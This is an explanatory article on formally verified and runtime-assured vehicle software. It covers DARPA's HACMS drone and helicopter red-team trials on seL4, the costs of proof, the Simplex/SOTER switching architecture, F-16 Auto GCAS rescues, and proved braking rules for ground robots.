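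The new software contained about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and DARPA's *HACMS* gives the total as 100,000 lines. People probably wrote far fewer by hand, because the Ivory compiler produced so much of the C. The drone could hold its attitude, altitude and heading, but only about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation worked. The team handed the drone over after 16 months. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

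### Phase two: hostile software on board

Few owners can afford to replace nearly all of a vehicle's software. In the second phase, the researchers therefore put unverified software back on the drone. They gave it two computers, like the helicopter's. The flight computer stabilized and steered the drone, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and processed camera images. The camera software ran on Linux, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could take it over completely.

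They relied on seL4 to contain the damage. Under seL4, a program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a kind of pass, kept by the kernel, that specifies the object and the permitted operations. If the Linux partition has no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys, the kernel gives it no way to read them.

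The kernel's developers had proved that its C code behaves only as its specification allows. They then proved that no program can gain more authority than the access policy gives it or modify data without permission. They also proved that, under a stricter configuration, no program can learn another's information without permission. This last proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long something takes. For one family of processors, the developers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C, so a compiler bug could not undermine the result.

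On the drone, the radio component receives an encrypted command from the ground, the cryptography component decrypts and authenticates it, and the bus component sends it to the flight computer. The Linux partition connects only to the cryptography component, so that it can send image data to the ground. If the kernel enforces these connections and the cryptography component works correctly, someone who controls Linux cannot forge a command. The engineers can therefore leave the camera software unverified and concentrate on verifying the kernel and the cryptography component.

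A simple diagram of these connections turns into tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in setting them up could create a security hole. Klein and colleagues built a tool called CAmkES that generates the setup from the diagram, along with a proof that the two match. The chain of proofs was still incomplete in 2018. The proof about the start-up program covered a model of it rather than its code, the proofs about communication covered only one type of connection, and only an informal argument linked the theorems to the security of the whole aircraft.

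The Red Team tried again for six weeks and failed to break in remotely. This time they also had administrator access to the Linux partition and could run any code there. They could destroy the camera software, but not get out of the partition or disrupt the aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the partition during a flight. The camera software failed completely, but the drone kept flying normally.

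Boeing configured the helicopter in a similar way and flew it 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

### Phase three: a fence, a USB device and a rogue camera

Isolation can't stop a component from sending bad data through a channel it is allowed to use. If an aircraft navigates partly by camera, someone who controls the camera software might mislead the aircraft without leaving that software's partition. The mission software therefore checked the camera's data. In the third phase, the team also added a geofence, which overrides the rest of the software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area, whether an attack or an ordinary bug is sending it out. The team proved the functional correctness of the helicopter's geofence and of the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground, and used seL4 to protect both from tampering.

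One large component, the commercial operating system VxWorks, remained unverified. The helicopter's flight computer needed it because of the computer's hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had contact with the outside world only through the mission computer.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a course autonomously with a safety pilot on board. It faced two attacks during the flight. A compromised USB device, like one a maintenance worker might plug in, released a virus. Rogue camera software, standing in for a part sabotaged by its supplier, tried to change the waypoints and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. The USB attack went slightly beyond the original rules because someone has to plug the device in.

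### How much the attacks prove

In its final report, the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it had assessed. It described the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA, the sponsor, makes stronger claims in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), which urges the armed forces to adopt these tools. It says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. It adds that nobody has hacked the system to this day, and that a challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON also failed.

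The failed attack was only a test, though a demanding one, because professionals worked on it for six weeks with the source code. The mathematical guarantee also depends on which version of the kernel an aircraft runs. According to Klein and colleagues, the full set of proofs in 2018 applied to the kernel on ARMv7 processors. With the extensions for hosting guest systems such as Linux, only the proof of functional correctness applied. The helicopter's mission computer originally had an x86 processor, which could run seL4 but wasn't covered by these proofs. If Boeing kept that processor, the proofs covered a closely related kernel, which is good evidence about the helicopter's kernel but not a guarantee.

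The experiment also had no control group, so the before-and-after comparison shows that the combined changes worked, but not how much formal methods contributed. The original drone accepted unencrypted commands, so ordinary encryption would have stopped at least one of the baseline attacks without any proof. A memory-safe language and separate partitions would have helped too. To measure what the proofs added, DARPA would have needed a second team with the same time and money, using the best conventional methods against the same attackers.

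The attackers were not entirely independent of the designers, either. Kathleen Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, writes that they took part in design meetings. Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries" who pointed out problems for the team to fix in the next version. This involvement gave them unusually detailed knowledge of the aircraft, which makes its resistance to their attacks more impressive. It also means the final aircraft was strongest against the kinds of attack this group thought of.

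### What verified software cost

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and building it and eleven proving it correct. They spent another nine improving their proof tools, which explains why *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the total at about 22. HACMS did not pay for most of this work, because seL4 already existed. Together with the compiler CompCert, seL4 helped persuade DARPA that the programme could succeed.

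Fisher and colleagues compare eight pieces of verified software:

| Software | Lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert C compiler | 42,000 in total | 3 | Compiled code twice as fast as gcc's without optimisation, 7% to 12% slower than gcc's with it |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 in total | Under 5 | 80% of the xv6 file system's |
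| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than a twofold slowdown on most benchmarks |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 of code, 14,400 of proof | Not available | Equal to OpenSSL 0.9.1c |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 | Faster than Google's checker |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 in total | 0.75 | "Competitive" |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 in total | 0.5 | 24% overhead on ten websites |

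The seL4 speed includes a special fast route for common messages, which its developers also proved correct.

Fisher and colleagues regard seL4 as something of an outlier for effort, but note that only seL4 and CompCert were more than research prototypes. The projects that took less effort may have done so because they were less finished. Small programs can also take a lot of effort for their size. RockSalt needed 100 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 48 for seL4.

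Nobody tried to prove everything on the helicopter because it would have taken too much work. Its original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++. At seL4's rate of eleven person-years per 10,000 lines, a full proof would have taken about 96 person-years and more than four million lines of proof, not counting the Linux system underneath. Klein and colleagues claim that teams can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. That can be true only because each new project reuses the kernel and its proofs.

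### Old software inside a new structure

Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, yet they praise the second phase for showing how to secure an existing system. The two positions are compatible because the team left the old camera software unverified and verified the structure around it. John Launchbury, one of the programme's managers, called this a "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes.

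Klein and colleagues describe the retrofit as a sequence of steps, using a simplified version of the helicopter:

1. Engineers run the whole of the old mission software, including Linux, in one virtual machine on top of seL4. This alone adds no security, because an attacker who breaks into any part of the software can still reach the rest of it.
2. They divide the software among several virtual machines and allow only the narrowest necessary connections between them.
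3. They rewrite the critical parts, such as the ground link and the cryptography, to run directly on seL4 without Linux. The camera and WiFi software stay in a virtual machine.
4. They assess the whole system from its structure and from the evidence for each part.

Engineers can repeat the second step until the partitions are small enough, but each extra boundary slows communication and adds engineering work. An owner can stop after any step and still have a working aircraft. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the work on the helicopter.

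The retrofit solves a problem that made the NASA arm controller hard to check. Sharygina and colleagues had to ask programmers not to let one component directly alter another's data. The seL4 kernel stops one partition from altering another's data, whether or not the programmers followed any rules. Verifiers don't have to search old code for hidden connections between partitions, because the only connections are those the kernel permits.

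This works only for properties that follow from separation, such as "the camera software cannot command the motors." The arm controller's endless attempts at fault recovery came from an error inside the control software, and isolating that software would not have removed the error. Klein and colleagues accept this limit and expect the method to become less useful when a property depends on many or large trusted components. Such a retrofit therefore still includes some design for verification, since engineers must choose the boundaries and rewrite whatever the property depends on.

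### PROVERS and later vehicles

HACMS depended heavily on specialists. DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, aims to give ordinary software engineers tools for designing systems that are easy to prove correct, and for repairing proofs when the code changes. It lasts 42 months and has its own red team, according to DARPA's *PROVERS*. A separate research centre does the quantitative evaluation, which could provide some of the evidence on costs and benefits that HACMS lacked.

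Collins Aerospace, which leads one of the PROVERS teams, has taken the first step of the retrofit. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the company ran its existing mission software for groups of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real type of computer but no real aircraft. Cofer lists isolation and a smaller attack surface among the benefits. These apply at the boundary of the virtual machine, and the old software inside is as vulnerable as before. Because the software needs several processor cores and seL4's multicore support was unfinished, two of its applications had to run outside the test computer.

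The kernel's proofs have gradually come to cover what vehicles need. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, finished proving the functional correctness of seL4's mixed-criticality version for RISC-V processors. That version is meant for computers that run urgent and less urgent tasks side by side, as those in cars do. Under PROVERS, the company will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm processors. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm.

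The earlier proofs against information leaks depended on developers fixing each partition's share of processor time before the system started and never changing it. Proofcraft also removed this restriction. Since June 2026, a system can switch between several fixed schedules, such as a slower one for starting up and a more responsive one for normal operation. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on a proof that seL4 can block timing channels.

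Other vehicle projects are at an early stage. Abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026), the kernel's annual conference, describe a demonstration on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that police officers and soldiers throw into dangerous places. Another project has built proofs of concept for running the Robot Operating System on seL4 in army ground vehicles. A third uses the retrofit method on satellites, where engineers move old flight software out of a virtual machine one application at a time. The Chinese carmaker NIO presented a poster on SkyOS, its software platform for vehicles.

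In July 2026, Cofer still saw barriers to defence and aerospace companies using formal methods, according to the programme of the workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026). Having AI write the contracts, code and proofs might lower these barriers. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues have tried this at Collins (*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, 2026).

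DARPA has also moved some way from the advice to leave existing code alone. In June 2025 it announced a joint project with the US Air Force on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes tools that build models of a program's behaviour from its old source code. Testing after a typical software upgrade on such aircraft can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to shorten this by checking more of the software during development. The project should run for about two years and record the cost, time and expertise the tools require.

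## Aircraft with a simple safety controller behind a complex one

The geofence on Boeing's unmanned helicopter intervened only at the edge of the permitted area. Engineers can extend this arrangement to a whole aircraft or robot. A complex, unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified safety controller can take over from it.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. It consists of the main controller, the safety controller and a switch that determines which is in charge. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

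Sorting a list of names illustrates the idea. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring names that are in the wrong order, is slow but easy to prove correct, and faster methods are harder to prove correct. A programmer can run a fast method first and then run bubble sort on its output. If the fast method worked, bubble sort needs only one pass to confirm it. If the list is still out of order, bubble sort finishes sorting it. The programmer must make sure that the fast method stops and doesn't lose or change any names, but doesn't have to prove that it sorts correctly.

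An older way to make software reliable was diversity, in which separate teams write several versions of the same program. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, Sha showed that dividing the development effort in this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. Having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions by itself matters more.

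### When to hand over

A drone flying at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safety controller therefore has to take over while the system is still in the recoverable region. This region is the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, where a state includes position, speed and direction. Control switches whenever the main controller's next step could take the system out of the region.

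*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, gives an exact version of the rule. Every Δ seconds, the switch checks all the states that the robot could reach in the next 2Δ seconds, whatever commands the main controller gives. If all those states are in the recoverable region, the main controller stays in control. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

The rule covers two periods because the safety controller needs time to act. A robot that passes one check will stay in the region for at least 2Δ seconds, and the next check comes after Δ. If it fails that check, it still has Δ seconds left, during which the safety controller will run at least once. For a drone that has a top speed of 10 metres per second and checks its state ten times a second, 2Δ is 0.2 seconds, so the handover comes roughly two metres before the edge of the region.

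SOTER also returns control to the main controller once the safety controller has brought the robot into a smaller inner region. The programmer defines this region so that no controller starting there could take the robot out of the recoverable region within 2Δ seconds.

The theorem that the robot always stays safe depends on three main conditions:

- If the safety controller starts anywhere in the recoverable region, it never leaves.
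- No sequence of commands can take the robot from the inner region out of the recoverable region within 2Δ seconds.
- The switch and the safety controller both run on time.

None of these conditions concerns the main controller's code. The verifier only needs to know which commands the controller can issue. The controller could be a large neural network or a program that its supplier updates every week, and an update would not invalidate the proof. Without the switch, an engineer would have to prove that the main controller itself is safe.

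### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). It protects fighter pilots, and the pilot is the unverified main controller. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause unconsciousness, and pilots in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

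On the F-16, the system combines the aircraft's position and motion with data on its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the calculated time to impact triggers the recovery, because a recovery that starts at a fixed altitude may come too late in a fast, steep dive.

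A simplified calculation makes the reason clear. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force of five times the aircraft's weight. One of those five parts cancels gravity at the bottom of the curve, which leaves four to bend the flight path upward. The radius of the turn is therefore about

*r* = *v*²/(*g*(*n* − 1)) = 200²/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 metres

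where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load, here 5. By the time the aircraft is level, it has lost *r*(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. It was also descending at 100 metres per second before the pull-up began, so every second of delay adds another 100 metres. The height needed rises steeply with speed and dive angle:

| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in one second of delay | Total |
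|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 137 m | 100 m | 237 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 510 m | 173 m | 683 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 307 m | 150 m | 457 m |
| 300 m/s | 60° | 1,147 m | 260 m | 1,407 m |

These heights mark the edge of the recoverable region for this simple model. If the system needs a second to react, a pilot diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second can't start the pull-out below 237 metres. Protection always rules out some usable flying of this kind. A designer can reduce the loss by cutting the delay or using a harder pull-up.

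One real rescue fits the formula fairly well. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. According to Fighter Sweep, a website about fighter aviation, his F-16 was in a 55-degree dive at 10,800 feet, and Auto GCAS began the recovery about two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (335 metres per second). If the dive was still at 55 degrees, the formula gives an altitude loss of about 1,220 metres, or 4,000 feet, so the aircraft should have levelled out at around 4,750 feet. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, which evidently describes the same flight, reports that the jet fell below 4,400 feet. The formula leaves out the time the aircraft needs to roll upright and build up to 5 g, which would explain a somewhat greater loss.

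### How many aircraft it has saved

By April 2022, the Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin also counts 12 F-16s saved, with 13 pilots aboard, since the system entered service in late 2014.

The F-22 figure is disputed. The Air Force Safety Center counts three events as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three. In Alaska in 2020, a disoriented pilot rolled past the vertical and dived. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the aircraft was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. In 2021, a pilot searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight dived towards the Pacific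 at about 800 miles per hour. The software took over at 4,520 feet, and the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. Over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered without further help. Calling an event a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system, often with little evidence.

F-16 pilots have continued to die in ground collisions. In April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team flew upside down for about 22 seconds at roughly 5,500 feet above the ground, Air Combat Command reported, and then began a descending half-loop. The manoeuvre reached 8.56 g and incapacitated him for five seconds. He began to recover only about a second before impact, according to Air Force Times (2018). In December 2020, another pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and crashed in a Michigan forest. The *United States Air Force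 Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) lists degraded GPS as a contributing factor. Each crash is evidence against Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had a working copy of it, and about a third of F-16s had none in 2022.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths. This is the developer's own estimate, and the number of saves doesn't confirm it, because a fair test would also need the number of times a protected aircraft crashed. Other services evidently find the record persuasive. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

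### What the tests of Auto GCAS establish

The developers of Auto GCAS support it with tests and service experience, whereas SOTER has a theorem. During development, pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even a long run of successes in such tests would support only a limited claim. If the system pulled up correctly in all of 1,500 tests, for example, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 500, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply to real emergencies only if the tests were a random sample of them, which they can't be when the testers choose the dives.

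That is a much weaker claim than a proof would provide, but it comes from tests on real aircraft, with real sensor errors and delays. A theorem about the pull-up would have to assume limits on all of these. The two kinds of evidence also suit different needs. A system that rescues nine pilots in ten is well worth having on an aircraft with a human pilot, who will usually avoid the ground anyway. A safety controller behind an unverified neural network might have to intervene far more often, so it would need a much lower failure rate.

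### Drones with a theorem behind them

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that had to patrol a simulated city, visiting one point after another. Obstacles stood still, their positions were known in advance, and there was no wind. The researchers gave three parts of the drone's software their own safety controllers and switches:

- One protected the motion controller, which steers the drone from one waypoint to the next. The main version was a fast controller from a widely used autopilot, and the safety version came from a tool that generates controllers with a guaranteed limit on how far they stray from their path.
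- Another protected the route planner, into which the researchers had deliberately inserted bugs that sometimes sent the drone through obstacles.
- The last one watched the battery. It started a landing when the charge remaining after two more periods of the most wasteful possible flying might not be enough to land from the drone's greatest height. If landing takes up to 10% of the charge and such flying could use 1%, for example, the drone lands at 11%.

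With the fast controller alone, the drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly between four test points, but it sometimes hit obstacles. With the safety controller alone it took 24 seconds, and with the two together it took 14.

The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, in which the drone covered about 1,500 kilometres. A safety controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, or about once an hour, but the drone still crashed 34 times. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

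In every crash, the switch had triggered the handover, but the computer didn't run the safety controller soon enough. The theorem requires that controller to run within a fixed time, which the ordinary operating system in the experiment didn't guarantee. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successful interventions, roughly one handover in four failed. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. This is plausible, but they left testing it to future work. The crashes are a good argument for the verified kernels that now protect some military vehicles, because a proof about a safety controller is of little use if other software can delay the controller.

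Desai and colleagues describe the motion controller's safe region as all the space that no obstacle occupies. But the safety controller can meet the theorem's first condition there only if the region also excludes states in which the drone is flying too fast to avoid the nearest wall. Anyone applying the theorem to a new robot has to compute a region that accounts for speed, which may be harder than writing the switch.

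Another theorem shows that several protected parts remain safe when combined, provided no two control the same output. It doesn't cover cases where one safety controller depends on another. For instance, if the landing plan for a low battery were safe only with the slower motion controller, both parts would have to switch at the same moment. Desai and colleagues left this coordinated switching to future work.

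### An aviation standard for unverified software

Aviation regulators traditionally want evidence that developers followed strict processes while designing software. Developers can't easily supply this for a learned controller or a component bought from an ordinary supplier. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM in 2021, sets out an architecture that applicants can use for a complex function as an alternative to assurance at design time. The architecture provides run-time assurance, the general term for designs such as Simplex that keep a system safe by checking it during operation. The 2021 edition is current and replaces a 2017 version from ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft.

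The standard moves the burden of assurance to the monitor, the switch and the fallback. It doesn't give the recoverable region for a particular aircraft, so two applicants could follow the same architecture and still differ greatly in how well they calculated when to switch to the fallback.

Demand for this approach is likely to grow. AIAA (2026), the American aerospace engineers' society, relayed news in February that Air Force test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. An AI that flies such manoeuvres would be very hard to prove safe in every situation, but a check on height and speed remains simple however complex the manoeuvre is.

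### Needless takeovers

A switch that acts too early is safe but annoying, and in combat it could be dangerous. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists a requirement that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Fighter Sweep interviewed a number of F-16 pilots and found none who disliked Auto GCAS, which is encouraging, though the sample was small and informal.

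SOTER's rule is more pessimistic. It assumes that the main controller might issue the worst possible command at any moment, even if that controller would never do so. The drone may therefore switch to the safety controller near a wall when it was about to turn away. Verifiers could narrow the set of commands by studying the main controller, but they would have to repeat the study whenever that controller changed. Checking more often also helps, since a shorter Δ means a smaller margin. If the inner region is too close to the edge, however, the drone may keep switching between the two controllers.

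Engineers can also calculate the recoverable region more precisely by having an onboard computer do it while the robot is operating. A region computed in advance has to allow for the worst case, but one computed from the robot's actual state is often larger. The onboard calculation must finish before the next check, and its software must also be verified.

### A switch that trusts its sensors

The switch can protect a robot only if its estimate of the robot's position is roughly right. SOTER's theorem assumes that the software estimating the drone's position is accurate within known limits. If the estimated height of a diving aircraft could be wrong by 50 metres, the handover has to happen 50 metres higher, and if the error has no known limit, nobody can calculate a safe margin. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a version for the Robot Operating System, suggests letting the safety controller use only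 reliable sensors, but this is a partial remedy because the switch needs trustworthy data too.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as AFRL explains, and either can fail. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit and the backup both failed in bad weather, though the pilot ejected safely (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). Civilian pilots face a similar problem. *When GPS Fails* (Godlewski, 2026) describes a preliminary report in which American accident investigators examine whether military signal jamming played a part in a fatal air-ambulance crash. When position data become unreliable, a collision-avoidance system can either stop protecting the pilot or risk pulling up unnecessarily.

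In the F-22, the pilot instead sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as an artificial floor. The floor doesn't follow the terrain, so the software doesn't need a detailed map, but the pilot can't fly anywhere below it, even in valleys where there is plenty of room. The F-16's method gives up less airspace but needs more data.

Damage to the aircraft can also stop the switch from keeping it safe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. Suppose a damaged wing limits the pull-up to 3 g in the 30-degree dive above. The aircraft would then lose 273 metres instead of 137, and a handover at the old height would come too late. The designers would need to have the system detect the damage and recalculate the region, or always keep enough height in reserve for the weaker pull-up.

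Even a correct switch prevents only the accidents its specification covers. Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes into the ground, but mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. The laboratory developed a system that handles both dangers and flight-tested it in 2017. To protect against collisions from every direction, the system needs a fast, encrypted data link so that aircraft can share their positions, and AFRL says no suitable link is in service yet.

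### When there is no simple fallback

A ground robot can often make itself safe by braking, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. When Auto GCAS saves a fighter by pulling up, the jet is only temporarily safe. Someone still has to fly it home, so the system works best if the pilot wakes up or regains control.

*PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land if the pilot is incapacitated. It responds to the loss of the pilot rather than to the aircraft reaching the edge of a recoverable region, so it isn't a Simplex switch. But a pilotless passenger aircraft whose main controller failed would need a fallback with similar abilities.

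A fallback like Garmin Autoland is not simple, because it has to find a runway within range, avoid bad weather and other aircraft, and fly the whole approach. Its recoverable region depends on fuel and on which airports are open, so engineers can't reduce it to a formula for height and speed alone. More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, but it has only one recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). That activation succeeded, but one success is far too little to establish a failure rate.

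## A ground robot with a proved rule for when to brake

A ground robot whose fallback is to brake is recoverable as long as it can still stop before hitting any obstacle. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) states this condition as a formula and proves that a robot obeying it never hits a stationary obstacle. Members of the same group at Carnegie Mellon University later built tools that extend such proofs to the machine code on a real robot.

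### The robot in the model

The model treats the robot as a point with a position, a heading and a speed *v*. To account for the robot's width and length, engineers enlarge every obstacle by the robot's shape. The motor can increase the speed by at most *A* metres per second every second, and the brakes can reduce it by at least *b*. The control period ε is the longest time between one decision and the next, including delays in sensing, calculation and the motors. Without a limit on ε, the controller might never run, so nothing could be proved.

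The robot drives forward along straight lines and arcs. At each decision it can brake fully, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate. It may take the last option only if it is far enough from every obstacle, and the proof has to establish how far that is.

The model doesn't specify which curve the robot prefers or how it plans a route, so the proof covers any planner whose choices pass the distance test. The limits *A*, *b* and ε are symbols rather than numbers, so an engineer who fits better brakes only has to insert a new value.

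### Deriving the rule

Suppose the hospital's linen cart is moving at speed *v* towards a wall and decides to accelerate. It may not get another chance to decide for ε seconds. In that time it travels *v*ε + *A*ε²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *A*ε. Braking from a speed *u* takes *u*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *u*/2, which uses up *u*²/(2*b*) metres. The cart therefore needs more than

*v*ε + *A*ε²/2 + (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*)

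metres of clear floor. Multiplying out the square and regrouping gives the form that Mitsch and colleagues use:

distance > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

The term *v*²/(2*b*) is the distance the cart would need to stop if it braked at once. The rest is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates for one more period first. The cart covers *A*ε²/2 + ε*v* metres during that period, and the speed it gains adds *A*/*b* times that distance to its braking distance.

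At 1 metre per second, with *A* and *b* both 1 m/s², the cart needs 0.71 metres of clearance if it decides ten times a second and 1.75 metres if it decides twice a second. The table also shows the highest speed at which the cart may still accelerate with 1.25 metres of clearance, a distance Mitsch and colleagues use for a corridor. The columns for moving obstacles use an extension of the rule, explained below.

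| Control period | Distance needed at 1 m/s, obstacle still | Distance needed at 1 m/s, obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s | Speed limit at 1.25 m, obstacle still | Speed limit at 1.25 m, obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.60 m | 1.70 m | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.71 m | 1.91 m | 1.39 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.75 m | 3.75 m | 0.73 m/s | Cannot set off |

Slow sensing therefore reduces the usable space even if the sensor is perfectly accurate. A hospital that wants faster deliveries may gain more from a quicker sensor than from a stronger motor, because a stronger motor increases *A* and so lengthens the required distance.

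The rule is also more cautious than it needs to be, because it assumes full acceleration. A refined version uses the robot's intended acceleration instead. At ten decisions a second, a cart holding its speed at 1 metre per second then needs 0.60 metres instead of 0.71. The cart can also brake gently where the original rule would have forced an emergency stop.

### The invariant that carries the proof

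The derivation covers one decision, but the cart makes thousands. To cover any number of them, Mitsch and colleagues used a loop invariant. This is a statement that is true at the start, stays true through every cycle, and implies safety whenever it is true. For stationary obstacles the invariant is

distance > *v*²/(2*b*)

In other words, the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. A robot that starts at rest, clear of the obstacle, satisfies this condition. The condition also implies safety, because *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative, so the distance must be greater than zero. The remaining step is to check the three options.

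If the robot stays at rest, nothing changes. If it brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount. For example, a cart 0.7 metres from a wall at 1 metre per second needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it has 0.2 metres to spare. After half a second of braking, it is moving at 0.5 metres per second and is 0.325 metres from the wall. It now needs 0.125 metres to stop, so it still has 0.2 metres to spare. If the robot accelerates, it has already passed the distance test, which requires enough room for a full period of acceleration followed by a stop.

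Curves make the proof harder because the exact position of a turning robot involves sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every arithmetic statement that includes them. Mitsch and colleagues avoided them by treating the two components of the heading as ordinary variables that change as the robot turns. They then proved only that the robot stays inside a square around its starting point, with each side as far from that point as the robot has driven. This holds however the path bends, because the robot can't be further from its starting point than the distance it has driven.

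The square wastes some space. If an obstacle is 0.6 metres away along each axis of the map, its true distance is 0.85 metres, but the rule counts only 0.6. The square wastes more when the robot drives in a tight circle. A robot circling at 4 metres per second with a control period of one second drives 4 metres between decisions, but on a small enough circle it never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started. Another version of the rule measures the obstacle's distance from the circle and lets the robot use whichever test is more permissive.

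Simplifications like the square help keep the arithmetic manageable. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, explain that algorithms can decide statements about polynomials over the real numbers, but their worst-case running time is doubly exponential. This arithmetic is commonly the bottleneck. In the obstacle-avoidance work, the theorem prover KeYmaera automated 85% of the proof steps. The researchers supplied the invariants, and most of the remaining steps were for simplifying the arithmetic.

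### Why the robot may still be hit

If obstacles can move at up to *V* metres per second in any direction, the robot has to allow for one coming straight at it. Accelerating for one control period and then stopping takes ε + (*v* + *A*ε)/*b* seconds, so the rule adds *V* times that to the required distance. For the cart at 1 metre per second with a control period of 0.1 seconds, the time is 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1 metre per second adds 1.2 metres, which raises the required distance from 0.71 to 1.91 metres.

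Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the robot is at rest if a collision happens, which roboticists call passive safety. No braking rule could guarantee more, because someone can always walk into a stationary robot. A theorem that excluded every collision would have to assume that people and other vehicles avoid the robot, whereas passive safety assumes only that they don't exceed a top speed.

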